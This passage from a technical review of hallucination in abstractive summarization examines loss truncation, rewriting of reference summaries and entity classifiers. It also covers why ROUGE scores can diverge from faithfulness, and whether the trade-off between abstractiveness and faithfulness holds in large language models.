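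On XSum, at least, filtering did not simply make a model avoid names. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts* trains a model to write a list of entities and then a summary that uses them. Training it only on references whose entities all came from the article raised its score for matching the entities in test references of the same kind from 63.03 to 65.97. If the model had merely become vaguer, it should have missed more of them.

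### Ignoring references that are hard to predict

Kang and Hashimoto use the model's loss to decide which references to ignore, a method they call loss truncation. They first train the model normally on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which references are bad. They then track the losses on recent examples and skip any example whose loss is in the top fraction c of them.

The choice is based on the Gigaword headlines described above, where unsupported facts raised the loss. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss over 40 required some hallucination.

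Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical justification. Instead of the usual loss, they would ideally minimize the total variation distance (TV), which measures how well a perfect classifier could tell the model's summaries from human ones. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. They prove that

TV² ≤ ½ × KL + 2c + c²

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model is from matching the references that remain. A small share of bad references can make the ordinary loss infinite but adds only a limited amount here.

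This guarantee does not cover their main experiment, though. They set c to 0.6 for Gigaword, so the last two terms add up to 1.56, but TV² can never be more than 1. The formula gives a useful limit only when c is below about 0.41, so only the experimental results can justify ignoring 60% of the data.

In that experiment, crowd workers rated how much of the information in each generated headline was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with the usual search for a high-probability headline. The human-written headlines scored 3.63, below loss truncation, since about a third of them contained facts missing from the article.

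But the 3.79 came from combining truncation with a second step. Kang and Hashimoto also generated many headlines for each article and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. They did not have the truncated model rated without this step, so we cannot tell how much truncation contributed. The second step made the headlines much less varied, reducing a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12.

Loss truncation must also discard many good references. If 35% of the headlines need unsupported facts and the method ignores 60% of all headlines, it discards at least 25 of every 65 supported ones. The discarded headlines are the hardest for the model to predict, and a good paraphrase can be hard to predict for the same reason as an invented fact. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, a goalkeeper was "partially successful" against a ban. This accurate rewording had a high loss, while the copied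 words around it had a low one.

On XSum, Goyal and colleagues found that ignoring whole summaries did not improve faithfulness. They think that three or four bad words in a 20-word summary have too little effect on its average loss. The method may have worked better on Gigaword because its headlines are only about eight words long.

One study trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps ignored the half of the words in the reference summaries with the highest loss. According to the study's automatic detector, this made BART's summaries more faithful without making them less abstractive.

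In one example, the reference summary says that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018", but the article does not mention his first name, the Championship or 2018. The method correctly excluded all three, as well as the unsupported "two", but it failed to exclude "year", which was easy to predict once "two" had appeared.

### Rewriting references

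*Learning to Revise References* deals with data too noisy for either method. The task is to summarize a hospital stay from the notes staff wrote during it, using part of the discharge summary as the reference. Only 60% of the medical entities in the references appear in the notes, and using automatic checks, the researchers found that 59% of reference sentences lacked full support. Removing every example with an unsupported sentence would leave little to train on, so they rewrote the unsupported sentences instead.

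The researchers had no human-written corrections to train on, so they took sentences that the notes supported and corrupted them by swapping medical terms and deleting words. A second model learned to restore the original sentence from the corrupted one and the relevant notes. Given a real unsupported sentence, it wrote ten possible replacements with different amounts of copying, and an automatic score was used to pick the best one.

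The table shows how summarizers performed after training on each version of the references. All the scores are automatic.

| Training references | Hallucinated medical entities | Summary sentences judged supported | Supported reference entities included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Original, with loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Filtered for support | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
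| Unsupported sentences replaced by copied ones | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, less abstractive | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, more abstractive | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the rate of hallucinated entities, while loss truncation barely changed it. Rewriting lowered the rate much more and also increased the number of supported entities in the summaries, so the improvement did not come from leaving information out. The less abstractive rewrites produced slightly more faithful summaries than copied sentences did. Training on references that copy more is therefore not always the best way to reduce hallucination.

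However, these scores probably favor rewriting, because the researchers chose the rewritten sentences partly by their similarity to the notes and used a similar check on entities both to decide which sentences needed rewriting and to score the final summaries. The human evidence is more modest. One clinician rated summaries of ten hospital stays from 1 to 5. The average rating for consistency with the notes was 1.5 using the original references, 3.2 using the filtered ones and 3.5 using the more abstractive rewrites. The rewrites were rated lowest for coherence, at 2.7 against 3.5 for the originals, perhaps because the method changes each sentence without considering the rest of the summary.

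Rewriting a reference can also introduce new errors. In the paper's main example, the original sentence is about cough medicine that does not appear in the notes. In the replacement, the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the ward. But according to the notes, the emergency department had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, and on arrival she felt she no longer needed it. The replacement passed the check because the notes contain the right terms, but it appears to be an intrinsic hallucination.

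Reference quality still matters for larger models. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) fine-tuned the language models Mistral and Zephyr on hospital summaries and found them highly prone to hallucinating entities.

### When the additions are true

All these remedies treat unsupported content as noise. Cao, Dong and Cheung argue in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that some of it is useful. In their example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A reader who does not follow European politics would probably prefer the summary.

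In one study, annotators labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Of the entities, 15.5% were true additions not found in the article, 14.8% were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm, and 1.9% misused information from the article. About half of the additions were therefore true, a far higher share than Maynez and colleagues found.

The two studies used different models and judged different units of text. BART is a stronger model than the ones Maynez and colleagues tested. Their study also judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made it count as wrong even if its other additions were true. Judging single entities can instead miss a false detail elsewhere in the summary. One summary that Cao and colleagues use to illustrate true additions correctly places Keira Knightley's wedding in France and gives her husband's nationality,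 but it also calls her "Oscar-winning" when she had only been nominated.

To keep the true additions, a system has to recognize them. Checking whether an entity appears in the article identified hallucinated entities with 92.9% accuracy, as good as Cao and colleagues' classifier, but this check treats every addition as an error. To judge truth, their classifier also compares how probable an entity is with and without the article. False additions tend to have a low probability either way. The classifier correctly labeled 91.0% of entities as true or not, compared with 81.3% for the simple check, but its accuracy fell to 78.5% on data adapted from Maynez and colleagues.

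Cao and colleagues used the classifier during training to penalize only the entities it labelled false. With a moderate penalty, the share of entities missing from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2%. Ignoring the 70% of references with the highest loss reduced it only to 40.6%. The classifier labelled 90.1% of the penalized model's entities true, up from 82.8%, but this test favors the model because it was trained on the same classifier's judgements.

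Dong and colleagues also object to filtering out these entities, and they propose giving the model a source for them. They found that 31.6% of the missing locations in XSum references are directly linked to an entity in the article by Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire. They used a second model that could look up such facts to revise the entities in generated summaries, and it corrected "Oxfordshire". For entities that were not in the article, agreement with the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4% on XSum. The gain was under one point on a set of CNN/DM examples whose references included a location missing from the article.

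What a model learns from reference summaries goes out of date, whereas a database can be updated. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) found that models trained on XSum had learned to associate "Prime Minister" with "David Cameron", and PEGASUS still wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" when summarizing a later article, when he no longer held the office. The addition would have been correct when journalists wrote the training summaries, so a filter that kept true additions would have kept the references the model learned it from.

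## Why a higher ROUGE score can accompany more hallucination

Researchers use reference summaries both to train a model and to score its summaries. The usual score is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. No version of ROUGE uses the source article, so a matching word counts the same whether or not the article supports it.

### Calculating ROUGE

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary and the reference have in common, and ROUGE-2 counts the two-word runs. Both counts lead to three figures:

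recall = matches / (n-grams in the reference)

precision = matches / (n-grams in the summary)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. ROUGE-L uses the same formula with single words, but counts only the words in the longest common subsequence as matches, so they must appear in the same order in both texts. Papers usually report F1, often multiplied by 100. *BioPars* (2025), a paper on a Persian biomedical language model, gives a more general formula with a parameter, β, that can give recall more weight.

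If the reference is "Germany beat Argentina" and a model writes "Argentina beat Germany", the summary gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though it reverses the result. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are sensitive to word order, so they fall to 0 and 0.33. The same swap in a longer sentence would lower them much less.

### When the reference adds a fact

The article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London does not say when the election is. Suppose its reference summary is this invented 12-word sentence, "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives". Three models each write this sentence up to the word "election", but only the first includes "2016". The second leaves out the year, and the third gives a wrong one.

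| Summary | Matching words | Words in summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... the 2016 London mayoral election" | 9 | 9 | 0.857 | 0.842 |
| "... the London mayoral election" | 8 | 8 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| "... the 2012 London mayoral election" | 8 | 9 | 0.762 | 0.632 |

Only the summary without a year is faithful, and it has the second-highest score. Compared with leaving the year out, a correct guess adds 0.057 to ROUGE-1 and a wrong one subtracts 0.038, so guessing raises the average score if the model is right more than 40% of the time. The figures are the same for ROUGE-L. For ROUGE-2, the model needs to be right only one time in six, because leaving out the year also creates the bigram "the London", which is not in the reference.

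The 40% is half of 0.800, and the same relation holds for ROUGE-1 in general. If a summary has m matching words and the two texts have L words in total, its score is 2m/L. Adding a word with probability p of matching gives an expected score of 2(m + p)/(L + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than m/L, or half the current score. A summary with a lower score can therefore gain from less likely guesses. BERTS2S, the best system in the study by Maynez and colleagues, averaged 0.384 on XSum. A summary with that score would gain from any extra word with more than a 19% chance of being in the reference.

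If only recall counted, a guess could never lower the score, however unlikely it was.

Most models learn by predicting the reference's next word, not by maximizing ROUGE, so they do not make this calculation. But researchers use ROUGE scores to choose between models and settings, and some systems train on ROUGE directly. FastRL, for instance, uses ROUGE-L as a reward in learning which sentences to select, according to *SummEval* (2020), a comparison of summarization systems and metrics.

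Maynez and colleagues' results for the real Goldsmith article show how high a false summary can score. One system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets his party, his first name and the event wrong. It scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, though only 6.1 on ROUGE-2. Another system's summary scored 25.8 on ROUGE-2 even though it called him "Zac Goldwin" and made him a Labour candidate. It also included "2016", which is correct but not supported by the article. The highest scores, 66.7 on ROUGE-1 and 40.0 on ROUGE-2, went to a summary that the article does support.

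### When the reference leaves details out

Vague references can also distort the score. In another invented example, an article reports that a driver named John Reed died in a crash on the A64 road, and the reference is just "a driver has died after a crash".

| Summary | Matching words | Words in summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a driver has died after a fire" (false) | 6 | 7 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
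| "driver John Reed has died after a crash on the A64" (supported) | 6 | 11 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Both summaries match six of the reference's seven words, so their recall is the same. The supported summary scores lower because it has five words that the reference does not contain, and ROUGE treats correct details like any other unmatched words. The false summary has only one unmatched word, but that word misstates what happened.

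Correct paraphrases also lose credit under ROUGE. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an example about the Apollo 11 mission in which an inaccurate answer would score higher than an accurate one because it keeps the reference's phrases, while the accurate answer replaces "primary purpose" with "main goal".

A vague reference summary can make an error look right. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, discuss an article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks. The article recommends a length of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and says that raw pieces can be longer. One language model summary gives 2 to 3 inches for all sticks, which Yuan and Zhang mark as an error. The human-written reference also omits this distinction, so the incorrect summary matches it, and a summary that mentions raw pieces gets no credit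 for doing so.

### Correlations with human judgements

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgements of XSum summaries. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.431 for an entailment model, which compares the summary with the article itself. They report only the size of each correlation, not its sign.

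The correlation for ROUGE is low, but a strongly negative one would be surprising. Most of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, and a wrong name or date usually isn't in the reference either, so most of these guesses probably lowered the score.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) supports this explanation. Three annotators checked each sentence of 2,250 summaries and classified the errors. The study measured correlations while holding the system and dataset constant, because differences between CNN/DM and XSum could otherwise make a weak metric look good. ROUGE-1's correlation with faithfulness was only 0.12 on CNN/DM and 0.15 on XSum.

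To see which errors each metric detects, the study left out one type at a time and recalculated the correlation. ROUGE-L was best at detecting content that is not in the article. It had a negative correlation with errors about who did what, or where and when. A model can make such an error using only words from the reference, as in the Germany and Argentina example.

Maynez and colleagues also used an entailment model to choose among four systems' summaries, taking the highest-rated one for each of 500 articles. Compared with BERTS2S alone, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9.

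Some of this drop was unavoidable, since the other three systems had ROUGE-1 scores of only 30 to 32 and every switch away from BERTS2S was likely to lower the score. Choosing at random among the four would have given a ROUGE-1 of about 32.9 and 23.5% faithful summaries, so selecting by entailment did better than chance on both measures. After the researchers trained the entailment model further on their annotators' judgements, 31.7% of the selected summaries were faithful and ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.3, so a more faithful set of summaries does not have to score much lower.

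Maynez and colleagues advise using entailment scores alongside ROUGE rather than replacing it. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a system judged only on entailment could get a high score by copying that sentence every time.

### One model with different amounts of copying

The decoding experiment by Dreyer and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because it changed only the penalty or reward for copying. The table shows their ROUGE-L scores, measured on the full test sets, alongside the human judgements of faithfulness.

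| Decoding setting | CNN/DM: ROUGE-L | CNN/DM: faithfulness | Multi-News (800 words): ROUGE-L | Multi-News (800 words): faithfulness | XSum: ROUGE-L | XSum: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, h = 1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.8 | 53.7% |
| Reward, h = 2 | 37.9 | 94.8% | 44.8 | 82.2% | 36.0 | 51.7% |
| No change | 41.0 | 91.2% | 45.8 | 73.5% | 36.8 | 45.3% |
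| Penalty, h = 4 | 41.5 | 87.0% | 45.8 | 68.5% | 36.8 | 43.7% |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 39.3 | 76.7% | 44.0 | 53.5% | 36.3 | 40.7% |

With the mild penalty on copying, the CNN/DM model's ROUGE-L rose from 41.0 to 41.5 while its faithfulness fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. The half-point rise means little. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimate that when the gap between two systems' ROUGE scores is as small as it usually is in practice, ROUGE has close to zero correlation with human judgements of quality. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE did not reflect the four-point loss of faithfulness.

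Rewarding copying produced larger changes in the other direction. It raised the CNN/DM model's faithfulness by 3.6 points and lowered its ROUGE-L by 3.1. On XSum, the strongest reward raised faithfulness by 8.4 points and lowered ROUGE-L by 6. Choosing a setting by its ROUGE score would therefore rule out the most faithful summaries from all three models.

But reducing copying further, with the harsher penalty, lowered both ROUGE and faithfulness. ROUGE-L seems to be highest when a model copies about as much as it learned to, or a little less, whereas faithfulness is highest when it copies as much as possible.

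The scores in Katwe and colleagues' study of the Abstraction Ratio suggest that ROUGE depends heavily on the style of the references. BART took about 97% of the words in its summaries from the article on both datasets.

| ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM articles | XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on CNN/DM | 0.393 | 0.203 |
| PEGASUS, trained on XSum | 0.197 | 0.483 |

Each model scored well only on articles whose references resembled those it was trained on. Length probably explains part of this, since XSum references are only one sentence long. But BART's low score on XSum is very unlikely to be due to invented content, because nearly all its words came from the articles. Katwe and colleagues suggest that hallucination partly explains PEGASUS's low score on CNN/DM, but nobody checked its summaries for invented content.

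*GenerationPrograms* (2025) found a similar conflict between ROUGE and faithfulness when comparing ways to summarize retrieved documents for question answering. Extractive summaries were the most faithful on average according to an automatic detector, while abstractive ones had the highest ROUGE-L. Summaries written from extracted passages were similarly faithful to the extractive ones and scored higher on ROUGE-L.

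Training can also change how much ROUGE falls when a model becomes more factual. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* plots ROUGE against factuality for XSum models trained with different settings. At the same ROUGE score, penalizing only the entities that a classifier labelled false produced more factual summaries than ignoring the references with the highest loss.

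### Prompting strategies and reasoning models

Yuan and Zhang looked for a similar trade-off in large language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a plain request for a summary and then tried eight strategies that add steps:

- Four strategies add material to work from. The model thinks through the main points, extracts important sentences, writes and answers questions about the document, or cites a source sentence for each statement.
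- Two organize the work, either by summarizing the document in chunks or by writing a plan first.
- Two are reflective. The model revises its draft, or writes several summaries and picks the best.

Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, which work through a problem internally before answering, also received the plain request. Each system summarized 100 documents from each of eight datasets, covering news, dialogues, Reddit posts, how-to articles, scientific papers, novels and tables of results.

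Across the 12 systems, similarity to the reference correlated negatively with faithfulness (−0.685, p = 0.014). The reflective strategies scored high on similarity and low on faithfulness, and GPT-5 did the opposite. The plain request did fairly well on both.

For this result, however, Yuan and Zhang measured similarity with BERTScore rather than ROUGE. BERTScore compares words by their vector representations and so gives some credit for synonyms. They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, a detector that is itself a model and can be wrong. They also report average ROUGE scores and results from a second detector, SummaC, and these make the trade-off look much less certain. The correlation between ROUGE and AlignScore works out at −0.41, which could easily be chance with 12 systems. The correlation between ROUGE and SummaC is slightly positive, at 0.11.

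The reasoning models also account for much of the original correlation. Among the nine ways of prompting GPT-4.1, the correlation between BERTScore and AlignScore is only about −0.28. The rest of the pattern comes from comparing different models, which also differ in ways other than how closely they match a reference.

GPT-5's low similarity to the reference summaries may be partly due to length. Its summaries averaged 36% of the length of the source, compared with 29% for GPT-4.1's plain summaries, and details that the source supports but the reference omits lower a summary's precision. Two PhD students who rated five of the systems on three datasets gave GPT-5 the highest scores for faithfulness (4.42 out of 5) and completeness (4.48), but the lowest for conciseness (3.17). GPT-4.1 with extracted sentences had a much higher ROUGE score than GPT-5 but the lowest faithfulness rating, 3.98.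 The other three systems scored between 4.22 and 4.27 for faithfulness.

Yuan and Zhang also conclude that more abstractive summaries tend to score lower on both ROUGE and faithfulness. The table shows their average results for each group of systems.

| Systems | Abstractiveness | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 61.3% | 19.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1, reflective | 60.9% | 19.8 | 31.3 | 60.1 |
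| GPT-4.1, added material | 63.0% | 18.7 | 33.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1, organized | 67.0% | 17.1 | 30.1 | 63.8 |
| Reasoning models | 62.7% | 17.2 | 33.7 | 69.4 |

For GPT-4.1, ROUGE falls as abstractiveness rises. The reverse held on XSum, where a model that copied nearly everything got a very low ROUGE score. The link between abstractiveness and faithfulness is weaker. The organized summaries are the most abstractive and have the lowest SummaC score, but the reflective ones copy the most and score next lowest. AlignScore reverses the order of the three groups of strategies, so the most abstractive group scores highest. The most and least abstractive groups are also only six points apart in abstractiveness.

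The published tables also seem to contain mistakes. The strategy of thinking through the main points has identical faithfulness scores on all eight datasets with and without two example summaries in the prompt. On how-to articles, when the prompt includes no examples, eight systems have AlignScores between 38 and 47, and the other four between 77 and 94. A real difference between prompts is unlikely to be that large, so even the −0.685 is uncertain.

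Two further experiments varied how much a model reasoned but kept the request the same. As GPT-5 reasoned more, AlignScore fell on all three datasets tested, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. Results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, the largest reasoning budget lowered AlignScore from 0.88 to 0.75 but raised SummaC, another measure of faithfulness, from 0.48 to 0.53. BERTScore hardly changed.

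### When ROUGE and faithfulness agree

Rankings by ROUGE and by faithfulness are more likely to differ when the references include facts that the source does not support, or when researchers compare settings of one model that differ mainly in how much they copy. The rankings are more likely to match when one system is better overall.

In the study by Maynez and colleagues, BERTS2S had both the highest ROUGE-1 score and the largest share of faithful summaries. TranS2S, however, came second on ROUGE-1 (32.3) and was the least faithful, while PTGEN had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four (30.0) and was the second most faithful. The differences in ROUGE among the three weaker systems were not statistically significant, so their order on that measure may be due to chance.

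*SummEval* found stronger agreement on CNN/DM. Three experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles, and the study compared each system's average ratings with its automatic scores, which were computed with 11 references per article. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For faithfulness, tau was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.59 for ROUGE-2 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3, which counts three-word runs, but only 0.15 for ROUGE-L.

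*SummEval* suggests that this agreement may come from how much the systems copied. Density, which does not use a reference, had a tau of 0.65. On CNN/DM, a system that copies long passages will often match the reference and be faithful.

Zhang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgements in their benchmark of large language models. On CNN/DM, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was 0.54, which means that the two ranked about 77% of pairs of systems in the same order. On XSum, tau was −0.27, and only about 37% of pairs were ranked in the same order. ROUGE-L still had a tau of 0.71 with coherence on XSum. Annotators had found the XSum references coherent but judged only 37% of them faithful, compared with 84% for CNN/DM. A system that produced summaries like the XSum references could therefore be coherent and still add unsupported facts.

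To test whether the references were responsible, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 50 XSum articles. In a sample of the freelancers' summaries that included some for CNN/DM articles, annotators judged 93% faithful. When the researchers calculated ROUGE-L against the freelancers' XSum summaries, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive.

This is the best evidence that unsupported facts in the references can make ROUGE penalize faithful systems. But the new references were also longer, at about 50 words instead of one sentence, and three writers summarized each article. *References Matter* (2025) found that using more references improved the agreement between automatic scores and human judgements for the older systems in *SummEval*, so some of the improvement with the new references may have come from having several per article. Agreement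 was generally lower for summaries by large language models than for those by the older systems.

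## Whether the relation holds in large language models

Most of the experiments that linked copying to faithfulness used models fine-tuned on a single dataset. The relation could be weaker in large language models that summarize from an instruction. These models have trained much less on reference summaries with unsupported facts, though some instruction-tuning collections contain summarization datasets. Larger models also paraphrase better, so rewording may cause fewer mistakes.

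Stored knowledge tends to preserve the relation between abstractiveness and hallucination, because it gives a large model more details to add or to substitute for the source's own. Those details usually bring new words, so a model that uses them would still look both more abstractive and less faithful.

### Nine models on nine kinds of text

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, measured abstractiveness and human-judged faithfulness for nine models. They drew 200 texts from each of nine datasets, which cover news, how-to instructions, reports, medical papers, science fiction and four kinds of conversation. Every model summarized every text, and the language model Claude 2.1 then checked the summaries for errors. From each dataset, the researchers sampled 25 texts on which at least one model seemed to have hallucinated, for a total of 225 texts and 2,025 summaries.

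Three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence contained an error. Some texts are over 10,000 words, so the workers saw the most relevant source sentences highlighted, along with Claude's verdict and explanation. A summary's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences without an error, and its abstractiveness score is the average share of novel one-, three- and five-word sequences.

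| Group | Models and release dates | Average faithfulness | Correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned models | BART (2019), Flan-T5 (2022) | 80.4% to 84.1% | −0.24 |
| Open-weight language models | Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Phi-2 (all 2023) | 81.2% to 96.6% | −0.14 |
| Proprietary language models | Claude 2.1 (November 2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 versions) | 96.2% to 97.4% | 0.05 |

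The first two correlations are statistically significant and the third is not, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the trade-off exists only in the first two groups. It is weak even in those groups, where abstractiveness accounts for about 6% of the variation in faithfulness among the fine-tuned models' summaries and 2% among the open-weight models'.

Some of the correlation may come from pooling different kinds of summaries. Lee and colleagues used two versions of BART, one trained on CNN/DM for the articles and one trained on chat dialogues for the conversations. BART's faithfulness was 88% to 90% on the articles and 78% to 82% on the conversations. Models trained on CNN/DM copy heavily, so the conversation version probably copied less. If so, the correlation would partly reflect differences in training data and type of text. Among the open-weight models, Phi-2 scored 81.2% while the other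 three scored at least 91.8%. If Phi-2 also used the most new wording, this one model could account for much of the −0.14.

### What the proprietary result rules out

The three proprietary models were so faithful that there was little variation in faithfulness for abstractiveness to explain. Their summaries averaged about four sentences, so one unfaithful sentence lowered a summary's score by roughly 25 points. An average of 97% therefore means that only about one summary in eight contained an error, if most of those had just one. The rest scored 100%, regardless of how much they copied.

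As a rough calculation, suppose the more abstractive half of a model's summaries is twice as likely to contain an error as the other half. If 45% of all the summaries contain errors, which is plausible for the fine-tuned models, the correlation between abstractiveness and being error-free is −0.30. If 12.5% contain errors, it is −0.13. The correlation weakens by more than half even though the more abstractive summaries are still twice as likely to contain an error.

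But it does not fall to zero. With 675 proprietary summaries, chance would usually move the correlation by less than 0.08 in either direction, though the margin is slightly wider because each text has three summaries. A true value of −0.13 is therefore hard to reconcile with the measured 0.05. The result is good evidence that rephrasing did not double the risk of error in these models, but a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. The evidence would be weaker if the three models all rephrased to much the same degree.

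Errors that the workers missed would also bring the correlation closer to zero, and they probably missed more in the proprietary summaries. Only 62 of the workers' 836 individual "error" judgements for the fine-tuned models were about sentences that Claude had judged correct, compared with 229 of 422 for the proprietary models. Claude's verdicts were therefore much less helpful for finding the stronger models' errors, which Lee and colleagues describe as subtler. The workers agreed with one another far less when they had no verdict to look at.

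The choice of texts had a limited effect on error rates. About two-thirds of the original 1,800 texts qualified, so excluding the rest raised error rates by a factor of about 1.5 at most. However, a text qualified if even one of nine models failed on it, and the weaker models failed most often, so many of the texts may be hard for BART or Phi-2 but not for GPT-4 Turbo. Every model seemed to summarize the excluded texts faithfully. If the models mostly copied from those texts, excluding them would have weakened the correlation in all three groups.

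Claude 2.1 also evaluated its own output along with that of the other models, and it ranked first for faithfulness. Lee and colleagues repeated the check with a second model, Llama 3 70B, which confirmed that 98.4% of the qualifying texts had led to a hallucination. This supports the choice of texts, but not Claude's judgments of its own sentences.

The kinds of error suggest that the relation really is weaker in the proprietary models. These models made fewer intrinsic errors than the other groups, and they almost never misstated how two things in the source were related, except in long conversations. Clumsy rewording and sentence fusion tend to produce these errors.

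In a side experiment on models' tendency to fill in missing details, the researchers replaced the places, times and phone numbers in 25 booking conversations with placeholders. All six models became less faithful, partly because they supplied details of their own. BART's faithfulness score fell by 3.8 points, GPT-4 Turbo's by 2.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 1.0. These differences fit the idea that fine-tuned models have learned to add more, but 25 conversations are too few to rank the models.

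Long and colleagues did find a relation in models of the same generation. In RAGTruth, a collection of annotated responses by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, responses that copied more from the source contained fewer hallucinations.

### Removing half of a model's weights

Changing a model and observing how its summaries change can give stronger evidence than comparing different models. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. They used pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They removed half of the weights from Mistral 7B (2023), OPT-IML 30B (2022) and three sizes of Llama 2 (2023).

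The experiments used two pruning methods. Wanda, the simpler one, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. Each method had one version that could remove weights anywhere in a layer and a stricter one that had to remove two of every four neighbouring weights.

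The original and pruned models summarized documents from five datasets, three of them from CNN/DM. Three automatic scores, two of them versions of SummaC, estimated the risk of hallucination. The pruned model had a significantly lower risk in 284 of 300 comparisons. Its summaries also tended to share more wording with the source, especially under the stricter version, which usually lowered the risk further. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, making the model rely more on the document.

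Across five pruning steps, from 10% to 50% of the weights, the correlation between hallucination risk and shared two-word runs was between −0.77 and −0.97, depending on the model and method. These correlations are not decisive, because five steps is a small sample and two quantities that both change steadily as pruning increases will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

The Llama 2 models are a problem for the idea that copying caused the improvement, because at lower pruning levels they copied less and still scored as more faithful. Their overlap with the source fell until 30% of the weights were removed and rose above the original level only near 50%, but hallucination risk was already falling before then. When the 13-billion-parameter model was pruned with Wanda, its risk relative to the original was 0.98 at 10% pruning, 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%.

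The automatic scores may also favour copying. SummaC looks for a source sentence that entails each summary sentence, and a copied sentence always has one. The third score, HaRiM+, depends partly on the probability that a summarization model assigns to the summary given the source, which is likely to be high for copied text.

Human judgements avoid this problem. Two people compared original and pruned summaries of 100 news articles, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how many times they picked each model's summary, excluding ties.

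| Which summary ... | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: pruned | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains more hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| leaves out more important information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| is closer in meaning to the source | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

Pruning clearly reduced hallucination in Llama 2 7B, while the difference for Mistral could be due to chance. The researchers chose these two models because the automatic scores showed the largest improvement for Llama and the smallest for Mistral. The pruned models also left out more of the important information and repeated themselves more, so some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

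The experiment shows that pruning can reduce hallucination, but not that copying is the reason, because pruning also changes a model's knowledge, its fluency and what it includes in a summary. Encouraging copying during decoding, without changing the weights, is a more targeted intervention. When *BLooP* did this with instruction-tuned models, the models produced fewer new n-grams and people judged their summaries more faithful, much as Dreyer and colleagues had found with BART.

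### How much newer models rephrase

*Not too long do read* had five open-weight models from 2025 write very short summaries of 35,621 scientific abstracts. The prompt included a target length and five example summaries written by researchers. The five models differed from one another much less than fine-tuned models did.

| Summaries by | Released | New words | New two-word runs | Average length in words |
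|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | January 2025 | 33.5% | 73.8% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 35.4% | 77.1% | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 37.7% | 80.7% | 153 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 39.2% | 80.9% | 62 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 39.9% | 81.6% | 43 |
| Researchers | | 46.1% | 86.3% | 25 |

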